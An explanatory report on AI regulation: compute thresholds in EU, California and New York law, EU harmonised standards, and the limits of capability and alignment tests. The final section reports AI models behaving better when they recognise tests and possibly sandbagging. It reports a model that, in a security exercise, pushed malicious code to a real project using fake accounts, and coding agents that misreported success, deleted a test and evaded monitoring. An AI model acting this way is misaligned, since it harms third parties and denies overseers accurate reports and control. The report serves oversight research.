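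Finally, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities, but its operation count leaves out the operations used to train the large one. New York's original law addressed this problem by covering models distilled from frontier models if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The state replaced that definition with California's in March 2026.

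The most direct evidence against the American threshold came from Anthropic in December 2026. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there guessed that the largest Claude models still exceed the threshold.

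If that guess is right, Anthropic remains a "frontier developer" in California, because training one model above 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each model separately, so the company could apparently have released most of its 2026 models without one. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway. A less careful company with equally efficient methods would not have to publish them, and if it never trained a model above 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not apply to it at all.

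Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high, which weakens the claim that outsiders can verify the count. A regulator who can inspect a company's records could still verify it, but independent researchers had evidently been unable to tell which models the law covered.

### What a sixfold yearly gain implies

Suppose that a certain capability required 10^26 operations in 2023, and that efficiency then improved sixfold each year. Three years later, the same capability would require

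10^26 ÷ 6³ = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

operations. That is about a twentieth of the European threshold. The requirement would have fallen below 10^25 after only 15 months.

This calculation is very sensitive to the rate. The Reason Foundation uses a slower one, a doubling every 16 months, which gives a gain of about 4.8 times over three years. The capability would then require 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and the European threshold would still cover it. The estimate from Ho and colleagues probably deserves more weight because it comes from recent general-purpose models, but the two published rates give results that differ 45-fold, which is a reason not to rely on either for an exact number.

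The calculation also assumes that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones, but many help small runs less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A company limited to 5 × 10^23 operations might therefore miss much of the gain that researchers measure in larger models.

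An average over many benchmarks also doesn't apply to every ability. Knowledge of rare facts may depend more on a model's size than skill at mathematics does, and nobody has established a separate rate for something like help with biological weapons. Some of the measured gain may also come from distillation, which requires a larger model to have been trained first. Legislators can therefore use the calculation to see which way a fixed threshold drifts, but not to decide where to set a new one.

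### Whether to raise or lower the thresholds

Most of the political pressure has been to raise the thresholds, because the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing, even though greater efficiency seems to call for lowering them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI similarly warns that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

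These arguments conflict because they assume different purposes. A government that wants to oversee every model able to help someone build a weapon should lower the threshold as such models take less computation to train, while one that wants to watch only the few most advanced models should raise it as those models use more. California has chosen the second purpose, at least in the text of its law, which calls for officials to keep the definition on models "at the frontier". But if some models that advanced the frontier used fewer than 10^26 operations, while less efficient ones used more, no single threshold will pick out the right group.

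The same disagreement has arisen over a draft US federal bill by Anthropic, which would classify models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October 2026 that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November Sacks argued that the threshold would burden smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

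Sacks is right that a fixed threshold will cover more companies each year. But given what Kaplan disclosed a few days later, the comparison with 10^27 can hold only for the very largest models. If a company can build a frontier model with less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^26 would not cover that model, while a threshold of 10^25 leaves some margin for further gains in efficiency.

### The defence of computation as a first filter

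*Training Compute Thresholds* argues that regulators should use training compute only to decide which models to examine, through notification and testing, and should base the required safeguards on the results. It does not claim that compute measures danger well, but an approximate measure is good enough for selecting models as long as it rarely misses a dangerous one. A dangerous model that is missed may never be examined, whereas the developer of a harmless model that is selected loses some time and money.

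This argument supports a fairly low threshold, with light initial duties and an easy way to exempt models that exceed it. It also requires a way to cover models below the threshold, which the European law provides. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An expert panel can alert the Commission to such models.

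California's law has no comparable route. In the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Lawmakers would therefore have to notice the danger and pass a bill before the state could oversee such a model.

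### Capability, revenue and combined tests

A regulator could instead measure capability directly and, for example, require extra precautions for any model that gives useful help with a biological weapon, however the developer trained it. But a developer can't run that test before the model exists, and experts may disagree about the result. SB 53 directs officials who reconsider its definitions to prefer tests that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Capability tests do poorly on all three criteria, which helps explain why lawmakers keep using computing-power thresholds.

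Some researchers have suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects efficiency, since a better method lowers it without extra computation. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

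Revenue is much easier to check. California's legislators added a revenue test of $100 million while the bill was in committee, to avoid overburdening startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final law raised it to $500 million. New York had defined large developers by their spending on computation, but its amended law uses revenue instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is a sensible guide to who can afford compliance staff but a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale may have almost no revenue.

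Combining tests can correct some of these faults, depending on how legislators combine them. In SB 53, a company must meet both the computation test and the revenue test before the strictest duties apply. The revenue test spares small companies, but those duties still do not cover a rich company whose models stay below 10^26 operations. If either test were enough, they would cover that company, along with many large firms that pose little risk. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of size, including market value, research spending, staff and training computation, and adds a separate capability requirement. This approach might identify the leading companies more accurately, but a company near several of the thresholds would struggle to predict whether the law applied to it.

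Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would add a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. To tell whether its model was covered, a company would need to know how much computation its rivals had used, which they usually keep secret. The threshold would also rise whenever someone trained a model with more computation than any before it, and the models that dropped below the threshold would be just as dangerous as before.

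### Who can change the numbers

| Threshold | Who can change it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Unchanged |
| California, 10^26 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Unchanged, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, 10^26 | The legislature | Unchanged, though the test for large developers now uses revenue |

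The Commission has the quickest procedure. It can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative process. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements as an example of a possible reason, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

The Commission's power to update the threshold has made little difference so far. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. That summer the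 EU amended other parts of the AI Act but did not change the threshold. Some delay is understandable, because companies want to know which rules will apply to a model they are already planning.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 also included a quicker procedure, which let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the annual recommendations in 2025, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly. The Department of Technology must consider scientific developments, public comments and similar thresholds elsewhere, and must align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. The alignment requirement could spread an error, since officials in each jurisdiction may treat the others' numbers as support for their own.

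The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Even if it recommends a new threshold on time and the legislature agrees during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after the governor signed the law. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it would fall more than fifty-fold over that period.

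New York's experience suggests that legislatures can sometimes move faster. The governor signed the original law on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the governor had negotiated the amendments with lawmakers as a condition of signing the original law, and the amendments left the 10^26 threshold unchanged.

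California may also make its 10^26 threshold less important without changing it. In November 2026 a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development and power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature adopts these recommendations, developers could no longer avoid every duty by staying below the threshold, but small companies would lose some of the protection it gives them.

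## European harmonised standards for high-risk AI

The AI Act's computing threshold applies only to general-purpose models. For other AI, a company's duties depend mainly on what people use the system for. For example, software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, and so does AI that performs a safety function in many medical devices. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the technical details to standards bodies. By October 2026, more than three years after the European Commission asked for the standards, only one had taken legal effect.

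### How a standard gives a company legal cover

Since 1985, under a policy known as the New Approach, European legislators have written "essential requirements" for products, and standards bodies have worked out how companies can meet them. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, describes the AI Act's standards as concrete ways to meet the Act's requirements. Companies need this help because the Act is vague. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure or test.

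The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to fill such gaps. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Without a harmonised standard, it has to decide for itself what accuracy is appropriate and be ready to defend that decision. Once the Commission has cited a standard on accuracy in the Official Journal, the company can follow it, and authorities will presume that the software meets Article 15. The authorities can still try to show that the software breaks the law, but the company does not have to defend its method from scratch.

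The presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a standard covers, as the European Commission noted in its 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC. For example, following a standard on accuracy would not create a presumption that a system meets the human oversight requirements.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, companies can ignore the standards and interpret the Act themselves, with the help of guides or legal opinions, but they then get no presumption of conformity. A weak method could become entrenched this way, because a company that knows a better test takes on legal risk by using it instead of the official one. The company will probably run the official test and may not pay for both.

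The European Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and described this review in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Officials check that a standard matches the Act, that its wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests are appropriate and reproducible. If a standard meets the legal conditions, they cannot change its technical content. The checks are sensible, but a standard could pass them without any evidence that following it reduces harm.

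### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and moves the deadline to August 2025 |
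| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules, and CEN and CENELEC publish their first standard |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal |
| December 2027 | Rules begin for listed uses such as hiring, 16 months late |
| August 2028 | Rules begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year late |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in standards, other guidance and the establishment of national enforcement authorities. Legislators wrote that keeping the original dates risked a significant increase in compliance costs. The standards are formally voluntary, but legislators evidently did not think the law could work without them.

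The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, which is how an organisation runs and checks its own work. It applies to providers of AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that follows it can therefore claim the presumption for its management system, but not for the accuracy of its software. The other standards were still in development in late October.

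### Why the drafting took so long

The committee started work before the law was final. The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the EU published the final Act, and replaced that request in June 2025, after the first deadline had passed.

The harder problem was agreeing on what would show that a system is safe enough. Engineers writing a standard for lift cables can agree to test a cable by hanging a known weight from it, but fairness in hiring software has no equally obvious test. Imagine 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified in the first and 30 in the second. Software that makes no mistakes would select only the qualified applicants. If a standard required equal selection rates, the software might select 40 from each group, rejecting at least ten qualified people from the first and accepting at least ten unqualified people from the second. Reasonable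 experts could defend either rule, and more data would not settle which is right.

If experts cannot agree on how to verify a certain kind of system, the standard may offer that system no way to comply, and the company would then have to satisfy the authorities by other means. The experts can also settle on vaguer text, such as a duty to choose a suitable measure of fairness and record the reasons. Vaguer text is easier to agree on, which may be partly why the first finished standard is about management.

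CEN and CENELEC work by consensus, so experts have to consider objections that a government department could overrule. Anyone interested can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. These steps take time, but they give people a chance to find mistakes before the standard has legal effect.

### Who takes part

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the AI standards. The Commission replied that, in a survey begun that March, more than half of JTC 21's experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent.

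It is hard to know who is right, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and some "independent" experts may be consultants with industry clients. The number of experts from each group is also a poor guide to influence, since drafting takes years of meetings and a large company can more easily afford to send people than a charity can. The Commission thinks it is reasonable for industry to have a central role, because companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

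The EU pays some other groups to take part. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives about €1.37 million a year, and the European Trade Union Confederation about €366,000, but these grants have to cover their work on standards in every field. ANEC has experts in all of the AI working groups, while the environmental group ECOS seems mostly to observe. Small firms have more influence than one might expect, because their association, Small Business Standards, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management.

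The public cannot read the committee's minutes, although the EU's Court of Justice treats cited standards as part of EU law and ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing those standards. The Commission argued that a draft is not yet law and that releasing the working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness.

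The Commission may be right about the law, but confidential minutes will make the standards harder to revise. The committees that later reviewed the 300-milligram cholesterol limit apparently had no record of the original reasoning to test. If JTC 21 agrees on a maximum error rate, outside researchers will need to know whether the number came from an experiment, what current products could achieve, or a late compromise.

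### Managing a process or achieving a result

A process standard such as EN 18286 governs how a company works. Such a standard might require a maker of hiring software to put someone in charge of testing, write down its test procedure, keep the results and correct the faults it finds. An auditor can confirm this from the company's records. But two companies that each follow their own procedure could both pass, even if one's software wrongly rejects 2 percent of qualified applicants and the other's rejects 20 percent.

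CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says consumers can expect "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". This is plausible, since a company that looks for faults will probably find some. But it is a prediction about how companies will use their procedures, and nobody has yet had time to compare the products of companies that follow EN 18286 with those of companies that don't.

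A performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve. It might require that hiring software wrongly reject no more than 5 percent of qualified applicants from any ethnic group. This would keep a product that wrongly rejects 20 percent off the market, if the test could detect the problem. Suppose a tester tries the software on 100 qualified applicants from a small minority and it rejects five of them. The software passes, but with so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 11 percent, so the true error rate could be twice the limit.

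Testing more people would narrow that range, but the tester also has to decide who is qualified. If the tester relies on recruiters' past decisions, software that copies the recruiters' prejudices will get a good score. The error rate is then a poor measure of fair treatment, and a precise limit on it could make the standard look more scientific than it is. A good result on last year's applicants may also not hold for those in another country.

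The Commission's checklist favours requirements on a product's design and properties over requirements on a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this preference badly, though Article 17 of the Act requires companies to have a quality management system. Starting with process requirements may be the right order when nobody knows what limit to set, because companies that have to test and keep records produce data that regulators or researchers could later use to work out a limit, if they can see it.

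### Whether the delay did more good than harm

Some of the delay probably prevented bad standards. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. If the committee had submitted those drafts on time, the Commission would have had to either reject them or give legal effect to standards it knew were flawed.

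The Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard on managing AI systems, could satisfy Article 17. It rejected the idea because the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in what they meant by risk and in what the management system was for. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. A company could protect its own objectives very well and still sell software that treats applicants unfairly. Accepting ISO/IEC 42001 could have given companies a standard much sooner, but they would have earned the presumption of conformity for managing a different kind of risk from the one the Act addresses.

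Errors in the first standards could also spread to later ones. Regulation 2026/1744 calls on the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and another product law, and these are supposed to build on the standards already cited. Machinery makers may also rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery law has its own. A faulty test for one requirement might therefore be used in several industries, and correcting it would mean revising every standard that contains it.

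Delaying a standard improves it only if someone uses the time to find out what works. Once the high-risk rules apply, companies will have to monitor their systems after selling them, which should produce useful evidence. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on that monitoring, three months before the first postponed rules take effect. The committee will therefore probably finish much of its work without the evidence the law was meant to generate.

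Job applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. Older laws on discrimination and personal data still give them some protection, but these do not replace the Act's requirements for the design and testing of high-risk systems.

The postponement will also affect people after 2027. A company that first sells a type of system before the rules begin can generally keep selling it without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The postponement extends this exemption to systems first sold during the extra 16 months. It also gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

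Businesses had complained about uncertainty more than about any particular test. In its 2025 proposal for the postponement, the European Commission reported that consultations had found a lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools, which threatened to raise costs for companies and public bodies. Some legal critics think the postponement missed the real problem. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Finished standards would reduce the uncertainty, but if Raposo is right, the requirements would still be excessive.

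The Commission seems to have been right to hold back weak standards, but that did not require legislators to postpone all the high-risk requirements. They could have started with duties that produce evidence, such as keeping test records and monitoring systems in use, and given companies longer to meet requirements that need an agreed technical test. Companies would still have faced some uncertainty, and several countries had no authority ready to enforce even these duties.

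### Common specifications and general-purpose models

If the standards bodies fail, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of conformity. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate (ai-act-law.eu). There must also be no suitable standard due for citation within a reasonable period, and the Commission must consult an advisory forum (European Commission, *Article 41*).

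CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, so the Commission could make a fair case for adopting common specifications. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would avoid the need for consensus among the experts on JTC 21, but the officials writing them would still lack the missing evidence and would have to choose between the same disputed measures of fairness and accuracy.

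The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It preferred to test the existing code of practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. This order is more cautious than the one it followed for high-risk systems. Companies can rely on an approved code to show that they meet their duties, but Regulation 2026/1744 confirms that codes give no presumption of conformity. A weak method in the code therefore has less legal protection than it would in a harmonised standard. The Commission cannot yet write common specifications for these models, because Article 41 allows them only after it has requested a standard.

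## Dangerous-capability and alignment tests as proof of safety

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards yet, so companies rely mainly on two kinds of test to argue that a new model is safe. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as helping a beginner make a virus. An alignment test measures whether a model tends to act as its developer intends, for example by following its instructions even when breaking them would let it finish a task faster.

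Dangerous-capability tests and alignment tests both produce useful evidence. But a company, regulator or customer can be misled by treating a good result as proof of safety, because the result supports that conclusion only if several other things are true.

### From a score to a safety claim

Suppose a company worries that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It might reason as follows.

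| Step | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Name a threat | A novice uses the model to make a dangerous virus | The company has thought of the threats that matter |
| Choose a task to measure | The model answers expert questions about problems in virology | People who get right answers from the model can also do the work |
| Draw out the model's best performance | Testers try many prompts and let the model reason for longer | Testers get as much out of the model as a determined attacker would |
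| Score the answers | A second AI model marks them | The marks are accurate and the model did not cheat |
| Compare the score with a cutoff | The model scores below the average virologist | Serious harm is unlikely below the cutoff |
| Decide | The company releases the model with its ordinary safeguards | The model behaves after release as it did in the test |

Each assumption may be reasonable, but the safety claim depends on all six. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53 percent. If any assumption is false, the score no longer supports the claim, though the model isn't necessarily dangerous. Some errors make a harmless model look dangerous.

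Large companies don't rely on a single score. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic makes its most formal argument about misalignment. That argument has eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had.

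Relying on several claims is safer than relying on one, since some may hold when others fail, but these claims are less independent than they look. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, Anthropic could be wrong about both hidden capabilities and unnoticed misalignment. The company lists this among the report's limitations and concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

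### Biology questions and laboratory work

AI models do very well on written biology tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems and found that their knowledge of chemistry and biology goes well beyond PhD level, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A company that judged danger by such scores would conclude that its models could already help a novice a great deal.

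*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they ran without their usual safety filters. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no teaching except safety training and a lesson on using AI, and the people who judged their work didn't know which group they were in.

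Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 percent), but chance could explain a difference of that size. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 percent), and chance is a less likely explanation. Still, the researchers compared several outcomes in more than one way, so one such result is unsurprising.

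This result doesn't prove that AI gave no help. So few people finished that the ratio between the two completion rates has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have more than doubled a novice's chance of success. By a standard calculation, for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, about 22 percent of the AI group would have had to finish, over three times the share in the internet group. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

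The trial also suggests why high scores did not lead to finished work. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when a task required analysing genetic sequences and recommending materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because videos show the manual technique. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

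A cheaper kind of study has participants work only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did longer coding tasks. This measures more than testing a model alone, because a novice has to ask the right questions and recognise a good answer, but it can't measure whether the same novice could keep cells alive.

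In mid-2025, question-and-answer scores probably overstated how much AI could help a novice in the laboratory. A company that relied on these scores would have erred on the side of caution, taking precautions it perhaps did not yet need.

The greater risk now is that people will use the trial itself as proof of safety. Hong's participants used models from the summer of 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, after the leading companies had released stronger ones. A standard that required a laboratory trial of every model would have the same problem, since such a trial takes longer than many models stay current. Trials would be more useful as an occasional check on the quicker tests. If researchers repeated Hong's trial every year or two, they could find out whether people using models with higher test scores eventually complete more laboratory work, and at roughly what score this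 begins.

### What a low score can show

A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it is unable to. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a confusing prompt, too little time to reason or a copy that was not running properly.

Even a thorough test can miss a dangerous capability. If a model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its true success rate is still about 3 percent. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. An attacker may need only one, and can often make more attempts than the testers did.

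Government testers have begun to write down how to get a model to perform at its best, which they call capability elicitation. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of public institutes from nine countries and the EU, issued its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises testers to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results only from a separate set. Otherwise they may find a prompt that happens to suit the questions being scored, and the score will be too high. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the final score.

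This is sound advice, but it mainly protects against overestimating a model. There is no equally simple rule for when testers have tried hard enough to avoid underestimating one. NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's own scores, which would expose a faulty copy but not an ability the developer had also missed.

A low score can also go out of date without any change to the model. techUK reports AISI's finding that scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, remains a key factor in what the best systems can do. If someone writes better scaffolding six months after release, the model may pass a test it failed before.

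A model could also do badly on a test on purpose. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, looked for this before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning and judged that the model was probably not holding back. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can inflate scores. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

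That check worked only because the written reasoning was informative and OpenAI's answers were accurate. Written reasoning may not stay informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people catch a model doing something undesirable. They found that many of these are weakening, some faster than they had expected when AISI warned of the problem in May. If they are right, testers will find it harder to tell a model that can't do something from one that chose not to.

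### Models that recognise a test

An alignment test is informative only if the model would act the same way when it wasn't being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

Suppose testers run 100 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. If the scenarios were representative of ordinary use, the testers could be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves less than about 3 percent of the time. But if the model considered in 96 of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and doing so improves its behaviour, only the other four give much evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. Four good results are compatible with misbehaviour in about half of such cases.

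This is the worst case, and there are reasons to think the real position is better. A model that considers whether something is a test may not conclude that it is one, and it may behave the same way whatever it suspects. A model might also wonder whether it is being tested during ordinary work, which would make the tests more representative than they seem. Judging this requires comparing how often a model suspects a test during tests with how often it does so in use, and the 96 percent figure covers only tests. However, NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the model may have recognised the test even in the four cases where it appeared not to suspect one.

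An accident at AISI shows how hard it can be to interpret better behaviour. In July 2026 the institute gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off some of the safeguards Anthropic applies to its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

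When investigators later put newer Claude models through similar scenarios, the models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Either explanation fits the scores, but the two have nearly opposite implications for safety. When AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack less often, which suggests that awareness does not explain everything.

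Researchers can avoid the problem by studying ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. One agent, for example, said it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one it could not convert. These figures probably reflect how agents behave at work better than laboratory scores do. But they come from two collections of programming sessions, and researchers can gather such evidence only after people start using a model.

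OpenAI has tried to get a similar estimate before release by simulating how people would use a new model. *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay from August 2026, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so half of OpenAI's predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were within that factor of the actual rate. This is encouraging for common faults. However, the method could not measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and at that rate a service handling a billion messages a day would have 5,000 cases a day. Safety claims about catastrophe concern behaviour that may be much rarer and may appear only in unusual situations.

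### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

In October 2026, METR published an outside assessment of part of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

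The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. A company can argue that its model can't cause a catastrophe, or that it could but won't. METR accepted something close to the first argument, which weakens with every improvement in capability. Once that argument fails, the company has to rely on its safeguards and on the second argument. The evidence for the second argument comes largely from alignment tests, and a model's awareness that it is being tested undermines these tests most directly.

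Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text but did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and was based on much more access, including extensive private data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended on anything removed. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated AI research. People who have seen much of the same evidence can evidently agree about how dangerous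 a model is and still disagree about which side of a cutoff it is on. A rule that attaches duties to the cutoff would turn that disagreement into a legal dispute.

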